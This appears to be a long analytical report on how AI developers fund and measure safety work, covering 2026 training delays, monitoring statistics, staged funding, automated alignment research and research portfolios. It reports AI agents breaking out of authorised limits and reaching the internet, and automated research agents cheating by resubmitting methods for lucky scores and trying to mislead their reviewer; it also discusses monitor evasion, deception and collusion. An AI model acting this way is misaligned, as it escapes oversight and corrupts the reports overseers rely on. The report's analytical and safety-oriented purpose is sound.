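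Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the safety share of published research. Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers from their titles. To his surprise, the share rose at OpenAI up to 2025 and fell at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment website. They also objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so counting publications leaves out much of their non-safety work. Finke himself calls the link between his measurement and what he wanted to measure dubious.

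### Delay as spending

Developers also accepted delays for safety in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff assessed these jobs one by one before restarting them.

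OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model got onto the internet. That month it also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

Some costs have continued since the pauses ended, including monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. The cost of monitoring will therefore grow as more of its models reach Sol's level.

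Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks its models train on, for several weeks in the summer. In the autumn, it postponed pretraining, held back general releases, and delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that dozens of people had already moved from the pretraining, RL and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring. The company used the time to set up restricted computing environments to protect its most sensitive model weights, replace some outside software with its own, and review its training data to improve alignment.

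Amodei called the delays "costly". Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive cost of slowing down. Neither company has given a figure for that cost.

The cost of delaying training depends on how much the delay postpones the model's release. Suppose a new model would earn $250 million a week more than the one it replaces. If a six-week delay in training postpones the release by six weeks, the company gives up $1.5 billion in revenue. If engineers use the time to prepare a smoother training run and make up four of those weeks, it gives up $500 million.

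Anthropic's delay may set the company back only a little, because it kept doing smaller-scale research and can apply most of what it learns in those weeks to the next model. A pause that also stopped this research would set the company back more but provide more time.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it would delay training its latest AI model, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't prove that investors thought the delay wouldn't cost Anthropic money because, as Tech Trenches points out, funds tracking a global index had to buy the shares that day. Investors had also known of the delay since the October prospectus, which warned that safety measures could reduce the company's revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

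Anthropic probably lost more from an earlier delay, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can't check how large that lead was, but the delay was nearly three times as long as the six-week one.

### Work done and risk reduced

Anthropic's count of more than 18,000 repaired security issues measures work done, and the reduction in risk could be large or almost nothing.

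Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a company's security flaws each give a thief an independent 10% chance of stealing a model's weights, and that thousands of others are harmless. With all 20 open, the thief has an 88% chance of succeeding. If the company fixes 15 of them, that chance falls to 41%. If it fixes only the harmless flaws, it can report thousands of repairs, but the thief's chance stays at 88%.

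The company could give better evidence by hiring the same skilled attackers before and after the repairs and publishing how often they got in. A fall from eight successes in ten attempts to one in ten would be much stronger evidence than the number of flaws.

Anthropic's figures on monitoring have a similar gap. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an online monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

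These figures show that the monitors cover a lot of activity, but not how many harmful actions they miss or how many of the blocks were false alarms. A developer can estimate the misses by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones. If it plants 200 and the monitors catch 180, they miss about 10% of actions like those, but they may miss a much larger share of kinds that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI ran this sort of test when it replayed its long-running model's tasks, but it did not publish a catch rate.

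A company that reports only its effort can look better by doing more of the easy work. Reporting only effort is probably unavoidable in the first weeks after an incident, when staff are still finding out what is wrong. But by January Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining, and it will not be able to tell that from the number of repairs.

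### What counts as safety work?

A company can report a higher safety share by counting more of its work as safety. For example, a hypothetical company might spend 4 of its 100 units of computation on safety research and another 8 on monitoring its agents. Its safety share is 4% if it counts only research and 12% if it includes monitoring. Either figure is defensible, but a company that switched from the first to the second could appear to have tripled its safety effort. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described Anthropic's 6% to 12% as going to "safety monitoring", although the company's own examples are mostly research.

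Much safety work also improves the product. Better security protects a company's most valuable asset from competitors as well as criminals, and customers will pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably. This work may prevent a lot of harm, so an account of safety should include it. But the company would have done much of it anyway, so it is weak evidence of how much the company is willing to give up for safety.

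Test scores are open to a similar problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability, and found that many of the safety scores correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore improve those scores just by building a more capable model and present the result as progress in safety.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model scores 77 on a truthfulness test, up from 60. If a model of the same capability would have scored 75 without any safety work, then safety work accounts for 2 points of the gain and greater capability for the other 15. The whole gain may help people who rely on the model's answers, but it isn't evidence that safety is keeping up with capability, because some dangers also grow with capability.

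Anyone who wants to limit capability research has to draw this line precisely, because companies will have a reason to dispute it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they largely ignore work that needs little computation. They concede that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but they reject it, partly because it would leave companies no allowance for safety research.

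Their rule leaves out work that uses few chips. It suits a limit on capability research better, because exempting such work makes little difference to the speed of AI progress, whereas a measure of safety effort that left it out could miss much of the most valuable safety research.

Larsen and Dean propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies regularly publish how they divide their computation and that independent auditors check the figures. In their illustrative example, capability research takes 64% of a company's computation and other research takes 4%. When capability research is limited to about 20%, other research rises to 11%, but the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company can therefore slow down a great deal while most of the computation it frees goes to products. A cap on capability research that is meant to increase safety research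 would also need a minimum share for safety.

### The charge of underinvestment

Some people who have seen the internal figures think the companies spend too little. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic around the beginning of September 2026, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned soon afterwards and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

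Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared within days of Coxon's resignation, and several rival executives endorsed it. Ghaffary reports that Altman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued instead that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. These replies concern speed and oversight, but do not show that the companies were spending enough on safety.

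Anthropic published its 6% figure five days after the essay. In his second essay, Amodei came closer to a direct answer, writing that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz partly accepts this. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that even its best standards remain badly inadequate. He also complains that its prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. It has not matched this commitment to speed with a minimum budget for safety.

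The charge of underinvestment is plausible, because shareholders stand to lose much less than the public and the one measured share is far below a third. But a low share does not prove the charge, since doubling safety researchers' allocation would achieve little if they already had all the chips they could use. If their promising experiments wait for weeks, as Leike's complaint suggests happened at OpenAI, the company is underinvesting even if its share looks generous. Developers could provide much better evidence by publishing how long safety researchers wait for computation and how many of their requests the company turns down.

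## Should safety money go into a few large bets or many staged ones?

Once a developer has set its safety budget, it can commit most of the money to one or two ambitious projects, or it can start many small ones and fund them in parts, with each part depending on the results of the last. Investors call the second approach staged funding.

### The case for betting heavily

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for risky philanthropy when he ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became a major funder of AI safety research. He wrote in *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) that the foundation was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected benefit was high enough. His model was venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. Philanthropy has had similar successes. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the plant breeding behind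 the Green Revolution, and the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for much of the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

When returns are this unequal, a cautious funder can easily lose most of the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects cost 1 each, one will return 500, and the rest will return nothing. Funding them all produces a net gain of 400. A funder that rejects the ten strangest saves 10, but loses 500 if the winner was among them. Karnofsky therefore thought that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, since other funders have usually already backed the ideas that have both.

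Some safety projects also need a minimum size. A half-built secure computing centre protects nothing, and research on deception needs models capable of deceiving. Time may also be short. If dangerous models are two years away, a one-year pilot uses half the available time.

Funders of safety research need good tests of whether a project worked even more than venture capitalists do. A venture capitalist eventually finds out which companies made money, and can lose no more than the investment when one fails. A safety project can fail without anyone noticing, and a developer that trusts a faulty method may train a more dangerous model because of it.

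### What a pilot is worth

Early evidence often takes little time or computing to gather. A week of work on a small model can show that an idea is hopeless before anyone uses months of a computing cluster's time on it. Fixed stages also help because people who have staked their reputation on a project find reasons to continue it. If all the money goes into one large project that rests on a mistaken assumption, all of it is lost.

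Running a pilot first can raise a project's expected gain. In an invented example, a project costs 10 and has a 10% chance of a result worth 200, so its expected gain is 20 − 10 = 10. The funder could instead spend 2 on a pilot and pay the other 8 only if the project passes. If 30% of projects pass, including every one that would succeed, the expected cost falls to 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 and the expected gain rises to 15.6.

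| Funding plan | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Expected gain | Benefit per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the whole project at once | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Pilot passes every eventual success | 4.4 | 20 | 15.6 | 4.5 |
| Pilot rejects half of the eventual successes | 4.4 | 10 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Pilot passes 30% of projects at random | 4.4 | 6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Funding in stages is worthwhile only when small trials predict the results of large ones. The pilot saves 5.6 on average, so for a single project it is worthwhile only if it rejects no more than 28% of eventual successes. With a prize of 1,000, the pilot still saves 5.6, but the expected benefit is 100, so it can reject no more than 5.6% of eventual successes. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for the projects with the largest possible returns.

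A weak pilot can still be useful when money is scarce. A funder with a budget of 100 can pay for ten projects in full, for an expected gain of 100. Even with the pilot that rejects half of the successes, the same budget covers about 23 projects, and the expected gain is about 127. The funder gets this larger gain only if 23 equally good projects exist. A rich company with few promising ideas should be much more reluctant to drop one on the result of a weak pilot.

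A pilot that passes too many projects does less harm than one that rejects good ones. If a pilot passes 60% of projects and keeps every success, the expected gain is still 13.2. But even a perfect pilot loses its whole advantage if the delay makes the result 28% likely to arrive too late to be useful.

### Evidence from other kinds of research

The best evidence for patient funding comes from the life sciences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. According to MIT News, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports scientists for five years, often renews the support, and urges them to take risks even if they may fail. The National Institutes of Health mostly funds specified projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance for failure.

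Azoulay and his colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on ordinary grants. They weighted the second group to resemble the first and compared how each group's output changed. HHMI support raised the number of papers by about 40% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. It also led to about a third more papers that were cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

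This is good evidence that people do bolder work when one failure will not end their funding. It is less clear how much of the effect came from the institute's patience, because it also offered freedom and generous support, and may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do well. Citations are a poor measure of whether research prevents harm, and AI can change a lot in five years.

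A funder can support scientists for years and still stop individual projects early. Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute could drop a bad idea after a month without losing their salaries. An AI developer could similarly guarantee a safety team's funding for several years while reviewing each of its projects every few months.

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), by the Canadian biologists Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie, however, concluded that many smaller grants would achieve more than a few large ones. The study looked at university researchers in three disciplines who held grants from Canada's main science funder, and compared each researcher's funding with four measures of impact over four years, including number of papers and citations. Better-funded researchers had somewhat more impact, but less per dollar, and researchers whose funding rose did not predictably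 produce more.

If impact grew with the square root of funding, for example, one grant of 4 units would produce 2 units of impact, while four grants of 1 unit each would produce 4 in total. That is a fair reason to prefer small grants for theory and for experiments on small models. It has little bearing on work that needs a frontier model, because nobody in the Canadian sample was choosing between small and very large amounts of computing power.

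Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, shows what a funder can do when delay is very harmful. The government committed more than $10 billion in 2020 and backed six main vaccine candidates, which used three technologies. It paid for doses to be made before trials had shown that the vaccines worked, accepting that it might have to throw some away. Regulators had authorised two of the vaccines by the end of that year.

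The programme stopped funding vaccines in stages but still required each one to pass its trials before the public received it. The government therefore risked money to save time, without taking the same kind of risk with safety. A developer could copy this by reserving chips and hiring engineers for a large safety project while the pilot is still running. The comparison is weaker for judging results, because alignment researchers have no measure nearly as good as counting infections among tens of thousands of volunteers.

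### OpenAI's unfinished bet

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to its Superalignment project, one of the largest bets on a single safety idea. The idea was that a team could build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at enormous scale to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. OpenAI also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

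Before OpenAI disbanded the team, the researchers ran an early test of one part of the plan. They used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5, far better than the weaker model but worse than if it had been trained on correct answers.

OpenAI had announced no milestones that the team had to meet to keep its funding, and the project ended for reasons other than a failed hypothesis. The team reportedly never received anything close to the promised computing power, and a large bet can fail simply because its sponsor does not provide the resources.

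### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic has since tested the idea in much smaller steps. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. A month later, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) returned to the problem of a weak model supervising a strong one. It scored each method from 0, if the strong model did no better than the weak one, to 1, if the strong model did as well as it could.

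Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on programming. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

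Anthropic tried only one method at that scale, with simple scoring, so the failure does not rule out the approach. But the failure shows why the second stage was necessary. Anthropic learned cheaply that the method did not transfer, whereas a company that went straight from the small result to a frontier model might have relied on supervision that did not work.

In a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, reward hacking and revealing private information. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result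 on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw. The agents continued for 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

The best methods reduced all ten failures on another test the agents did not know about, and they still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 Anthropic would pay one person for eight hours. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips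 used for training.

The contest favoured the agents, because they could learn from their results and the people could not. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and some of that was luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a hypothetical random measurement error of about 2 points, the best would typically look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic's most striking figures are that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, but these compare the agents' best method with the average human idea. The agents' method performed only 20% better than the best human idea.

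Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs performed about equally well. This suggests that agents can already do much of the trial and error when someone has defined the problem and built good tests for it.

Chen and colleagues also tried a production-scale model, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent needed only about 2,400 training examples.

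That result is more encouraging than the failed transfer in April, but the agent was improving its score on Petri, the same automated auditing tool used to measure the final result. In the small-model experiments, Petri had been an independent check. The score also covers only the ten chosen failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

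A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved each method. None of the cheating affected the reported results, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

These results justify spending more on automated research where good tests exist. They are much weaker support for OpenAI's original hope of aligning systems whose work people could no longer judge. Nobody has a reliable test for whether such systems are aligned, and some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment far slower. Anthropic suggested in April that the main bottleneck could become checking ideas rather than producing them. If so, funding better tests may now do more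 good than paying for more agents.

### ARIA's cancelled grant

*Safeguarded AI*, from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a £59 million programme that uses mathematics to prove that software and machinery will behave safely. The programme began in 2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. Ammann writes that it originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

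ARIA combined one large bet with many small ones. It funded more than 20 theory projects to develop a common mathematical language, and planned to give a single non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning. ARIA first offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for those proposals, required the winner to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere and report against technical milestones.

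ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant during the selection, before anyone received it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought companies would soon produce many of the needed abilities without ARIA's help, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. It had not occurred to him that he could end the selection so late until a colleague suggested stopping it immediately.

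Dalrymple had lost faith in the grant and still nearly completed the selection. Stages can stop a project only if someone at each one asks whether to continue. ARIA's milestones would have applied only after the award, so the most useful check was an informal conversation. The agency deserves credit for listening to the answer and publishing an account of what happened.

ARIA moved the £18 million into its mathematical tools, which it wants AI agents to use to write software that is proven correct. It also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, but let existing teams finish. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that quick international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

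ARIA plans to judge success by whether it can show the tools working on important real systems by the end of 2027. By May 2026 it had fully funded the tools but was still choosing some of the projects that would apply them, so it is too early to judge the result. ARIA kept its money out of one doubtful bet, but its new plan depends more heavily on frontier companies. Ammann lists as an open question whether those companies' models will remain steerable through 2030.

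### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind made a comparable bet on using sparse autoencoders to understand what happens inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand, such as deception or a legal document. The company published no budget for the work, but its earlier progress report listed two main goals for its interpretability team, and both concerned sparse autoencoders.

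In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the bet on a practical task. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious problems, these tools should already do something useful that simpler methods could not. They compared detectors built from sparse autoencoder features with linear probes at identifying harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity directly.

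The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new disguises. A detector that used a single feature could not learn the training examples. One that used about 20 features learned them but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept using them to explore data and debug models. It would consider returning to that research if researchers made significant progress on the main flaws.

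The team had not committed beforehand to stopping after one bad result, and Smith and colleagues write that this result alone would not have made them stop. Other groups had also found little benefit. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods matched several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. Later evidence mostly supports the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on an artificial case with known correct features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

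By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had applied the lesson to all of its work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on practical tasks connected to safety, and designing new methods only after simple ones have failed. This makes it harder for a team to spend years on an elegant tool that nobody needs. It could also exclude research that will become useful only with future models, which large bets are supposed to protect.

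Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputes what the 2025 test showed. He argues that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce a better detector of harmful requests, because using few features does not necessarily make a detector work better on new examples. If he is right, the test could have rejected a good tool, like the pilot that loses half of the eventual successes. He would have preferred a test in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a detector may rely on. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that several failures together had changed his mind, and that good uses for a really powerful tool should not have been so hard to find.

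Nanda's answer is persuasive for this decision, but Marks's objection applies to any staged project. A funder can reduce the danger by asking a project's strongest supporters, before the trial begins, which test they would accept as fair. Running Marks's test as well would probably have taken little work compared with the research already done on the tool.

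## How should safety research be spread across different approaches?

A developer's safety portfolio is how it divides money, people and computation among different approaches to safety. A developer that backs only one approach has nothing left if that approach fails. Google DeepMind could cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because its interpretability team had other methods. But if a developer backs too many approaches, none of them may get far enough to work.

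The idea of a portfolio comes from investing. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed that investors can reduce risk by holding assets that do not rise and fall together. Suppose two shares each have an expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An investor who puts half the money in each still expects 8%. If the shares move independently, the standard deviation falls to about 14 points. If they always move together, it stays at 20.

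### Why a safety funder is not an investor

A researcher on the Alignment Forum objected that this reasoning does not apply to AI safety. Investors will give up some expected return to avoid variance, but people who fund safety research want the largest possible reduction in the chance of catastrophe and have no separate reason to want that reduction to be predictable.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%. One project would certainly lower it by 2 percentage points, and another has an even chance of lowering it by 6 points or doing nothing. A safety funder should choose the second project because it leaves an overall chance of 17% instead of 18%, though an investor might prefer the certain one. The 17% already includes the possibility that the project fails, so penalizing the project for being risky would count that risk twice.

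The objection is correct, but it removes only one of the reasons to spread money. The same researcher thought a varied portfolio was probably worthwhile because the field would learn from it. Even a funder who doesn't care about variance may want to spread money, because each approach has diminishing returns or because one approach can work where another fails.

### When the better approach should get most of the money

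Teams usually run their most promising experiments first, so each additional dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the results from each approach grow with the square root of spending, and that approach A produces twice as much as approach B from the same sum. A funder who gives all 100 units of money to A gets 2 × √100 = 20 units of results. The best split, 80 to A and 20 to B, produces 2 × √80 + √20 ≈ 22.4.

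At the best split, the last unit spent on A adds as much as the last unit spent on B. An extra unit adds 1/√a to A's results and 1/(2√b) to B's, where a and b are the amounts already spent. These are equal when a is four times b, so A gets 80% of the budget. If A were three times as productive as B, it would get 90%.

Spreading the money also limits the loss from a wrong guess. If B turns out to be the better approach, the funder who gave 80% to A still gets 17.9 units, a fifth less than the best possible result, while a funder who gave everything to A gets 10.

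These shares depend on how quickly returns diminish. Under the square-root rule, doubling the money for an approach multiplies its results by about 1.4. If doubling the money multiplied the results by 1.7, A's share would rise to about 95%, and if it doubled the results, A should get all the money.

The returns on funding an approach can rise at first. Research is hard to do without colleagues in the same field, and some alignment methods may reduce risk only once they are complete. If two approaches each need 60 units of funding before they achieve anything, a funder who splits 100 units evenly gets nothing from either. AI safety is still small compared with the rest of machine learning, so it isn't obvious which approaches have reached diminishing returns.

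### Backups and missing parts

If two approaches each have a 40% chance of working, the value of funding both depends on whether either one alone would be enough and whether they tend to fail together.

| What safety requires | Approaches are independent | Approaches succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Either approach is enough | 64% | 40% |
| Both approaches must work | 16% | 40% |

When two research approaches each have a 40% chance of success and either would be enough, pursuing both raises the chance of success to 64% if they are independent, because both fail 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, pursuing both leaves the chance at 40%.

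The funder also has to consider what the money could do elsewhere. Suppose that spending the second approach's budget on the first would raise the first's chance of working from 40% to 50%. Funding both is better if the approaches are independent, and worse if they always succeed or fail together. If the funder is unsure which is true, funding both is better as long as the latter has less than about a 58% chance of being true.

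The calculation is different when both approaches have to work. A developer may need one method to make a model well behaved and another to stop thieves from stealing it. If each has an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that both work is only 16%. The developer cannot drop either method, and should usually give extra money to the one less likely to work. If one has an 80% chance and the other 20%, raising the lower chance by 10 points lifts the overall chance from 16% to 24%, but raising the higher one by 10 points lifts it only to 18%.

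People who call for a diverse portfolio often do not say whether they mean approaches that back each other up or approaches that form parts of one system. Two ways of detecting deception are mostly backups, while alignment and security are closer to parts of one system. A developer that counts both pairs simply as "two approaches" will misjudge the value of the second approach.

### Spreading over assumptions

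*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) proposes spreading research across different assumptions about future AI. If future systems use algorithms like today's, researchers can find many problems by testing current systems. If not, theory and alternative designs become more valuable. Researchers also differ on whether to define a goal explicitly or have the system learn it from people, how abstractly to describe a problem, and whether to build one unified system or many limited parts that can check one another.

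On this view, a project is worthwhile if it explores a reasonable assumption that others have neglected. Krakovna's example was MIRI, whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also suggested that funders could filter proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery, which would make it harder for one group's taste to shape the whole field.

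One of her examples was an experiment in which a system learned to do a backflip from human feedback, and developers now routinely use the same basic method to train chatbots. But her list of assumptions did not mention language models, which became the basis of frontier AI. A funder who covers every assumption on a list can still miss one that the list leaves out.

Krakovna's approach is good for finding assumptions that little research covers, but a funder still has to estimate what research on each one would achieve. If an assumption has a 1% chance of being true and nobody knows what research would help, it may be right not to fund work on it.

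### Spreading over arrival dates

Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, suggested in a talk that the field should prepare for several possible arrival dates for transformative AI. If it was less than 10 years away, a student starting a doctorate would be too late, and the most useful people would be those who could already influence the main developers. If it was 10 to 25 years away, people would have time to build careers and research fields. For 25 to 60 years, he would focus on sound foundations. For longer periods, he would focus on institutions that could help later generations solve unforeseen problems.

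Cotton-Barratt rejected focusing only on the most likely date. Scenarios also matter more when people have more leverage over them, which is how much a year of their work would change the outcome if that scenario came true. Multiplying probability by leverage is better, but it leaves out diminishing returns.

Suppose AI has a 40% chance of arriving soon and a 60% chance of arriving later, and that the same work has twice the leverage if it arrives soon. Multiplying probability by leverage gives the early scenario a score of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the later one 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A funder who ignored diminishing returns would spend everything on the early scenario. Under the square-root rule, in which returns grow with the square root of spending, the early scenario gets 64% of the money and the later one 36%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how the less urgent scenario can still warrant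 a large share.

He thought most projects should have one main scenario in mind, because work meant to be "generically good" regardless of when AI arrives may miss the best opportunities. People should also check that their work does no harm in the other scenarios. Someone who loudly predicted AI within five years might help if it arrived by then, but if it took 25 years, the public would be less likely to listen to the next warning.

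Individual researchers need not diversify the way a field does. Cotton-Barratt compared the field to a group of friends who must each do one of three tasks. Even if one friend is the best at everything, the group does well only if each person gets a suitable task. A skilled interpretability researcher may therefore do the most good by staying in interpretability, even when the field as a whole should move some money elsewhere.

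Cotton-Barratt's earliest scenario covers the 10 years to 2027. Because AI is now speeding up research at Anthropic, a funder should give more weight to work that could produce results within a year or two than Cotton-Barratt did in 2017. But the later scenarios are still possible, and people who start careers now will be useful if progress slows.

### Spreading over levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the uncertainty differently, by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and most of the danger comes from misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so they should not build one.

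Anthropic aimed its research mostly at the intermediate scenario, where it thought safety research would make the most difference. It expected steady improvements to existing training methods to help if the problem was on the easier side, and thought interpretability might be its best option if the problem was harder. In the pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that safety techniques could not prevent catastrophe and warn the world's institutions.

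This division is sensible because it matches each line of research to a situation where it would be useful. Research on measuring how safe a model is would be useful in all three situations. It can show that a safe model is safe, confirm that a repair worked, or provide evidence that developers should stop. Funders should therefore be slower to cut it than research that helps only if alignment turns out to be moderately hard.

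But Anthropic did not assign probabilities to the scenarios or say how it would divide its budget among them, so outsiders cannot tell whether its spending matches its beliefs. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. The plan for the pessimistic scenario is the weakest part, because it depends on a company announcing that its main product is too dangerous to build. Anthropic's 2026 delays show that it will sometimes accept commercial losses, but stopping altogether would cost far more.

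### Which methods would fail together?

Many developers hope to make up for the weakness of individual methods with defence in depth, which means using several protections so that if one fails, another can still work. Like Bowman's audits, these protections help most when they fail for different reasons.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment methods:

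- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model rates the answers against written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- AI debate, in which two models argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, which finds patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty and changes them.
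- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker models and then trains a stronger model on the combined work.

Dung and Mai asked whether each method could fail under any of seven conditions. One is a safety tax, where the method costs more or reduces performance more than developers will accept. Three others are very high or suddenly rising capabilities, deception that appears early in training, and collusion between AI systems. A fifth is emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. A method may also fail if judging work is no easier than doing it, or if a model learns the wrong general lesson from its alignment training.

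In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition has a real chance of defeating the method.

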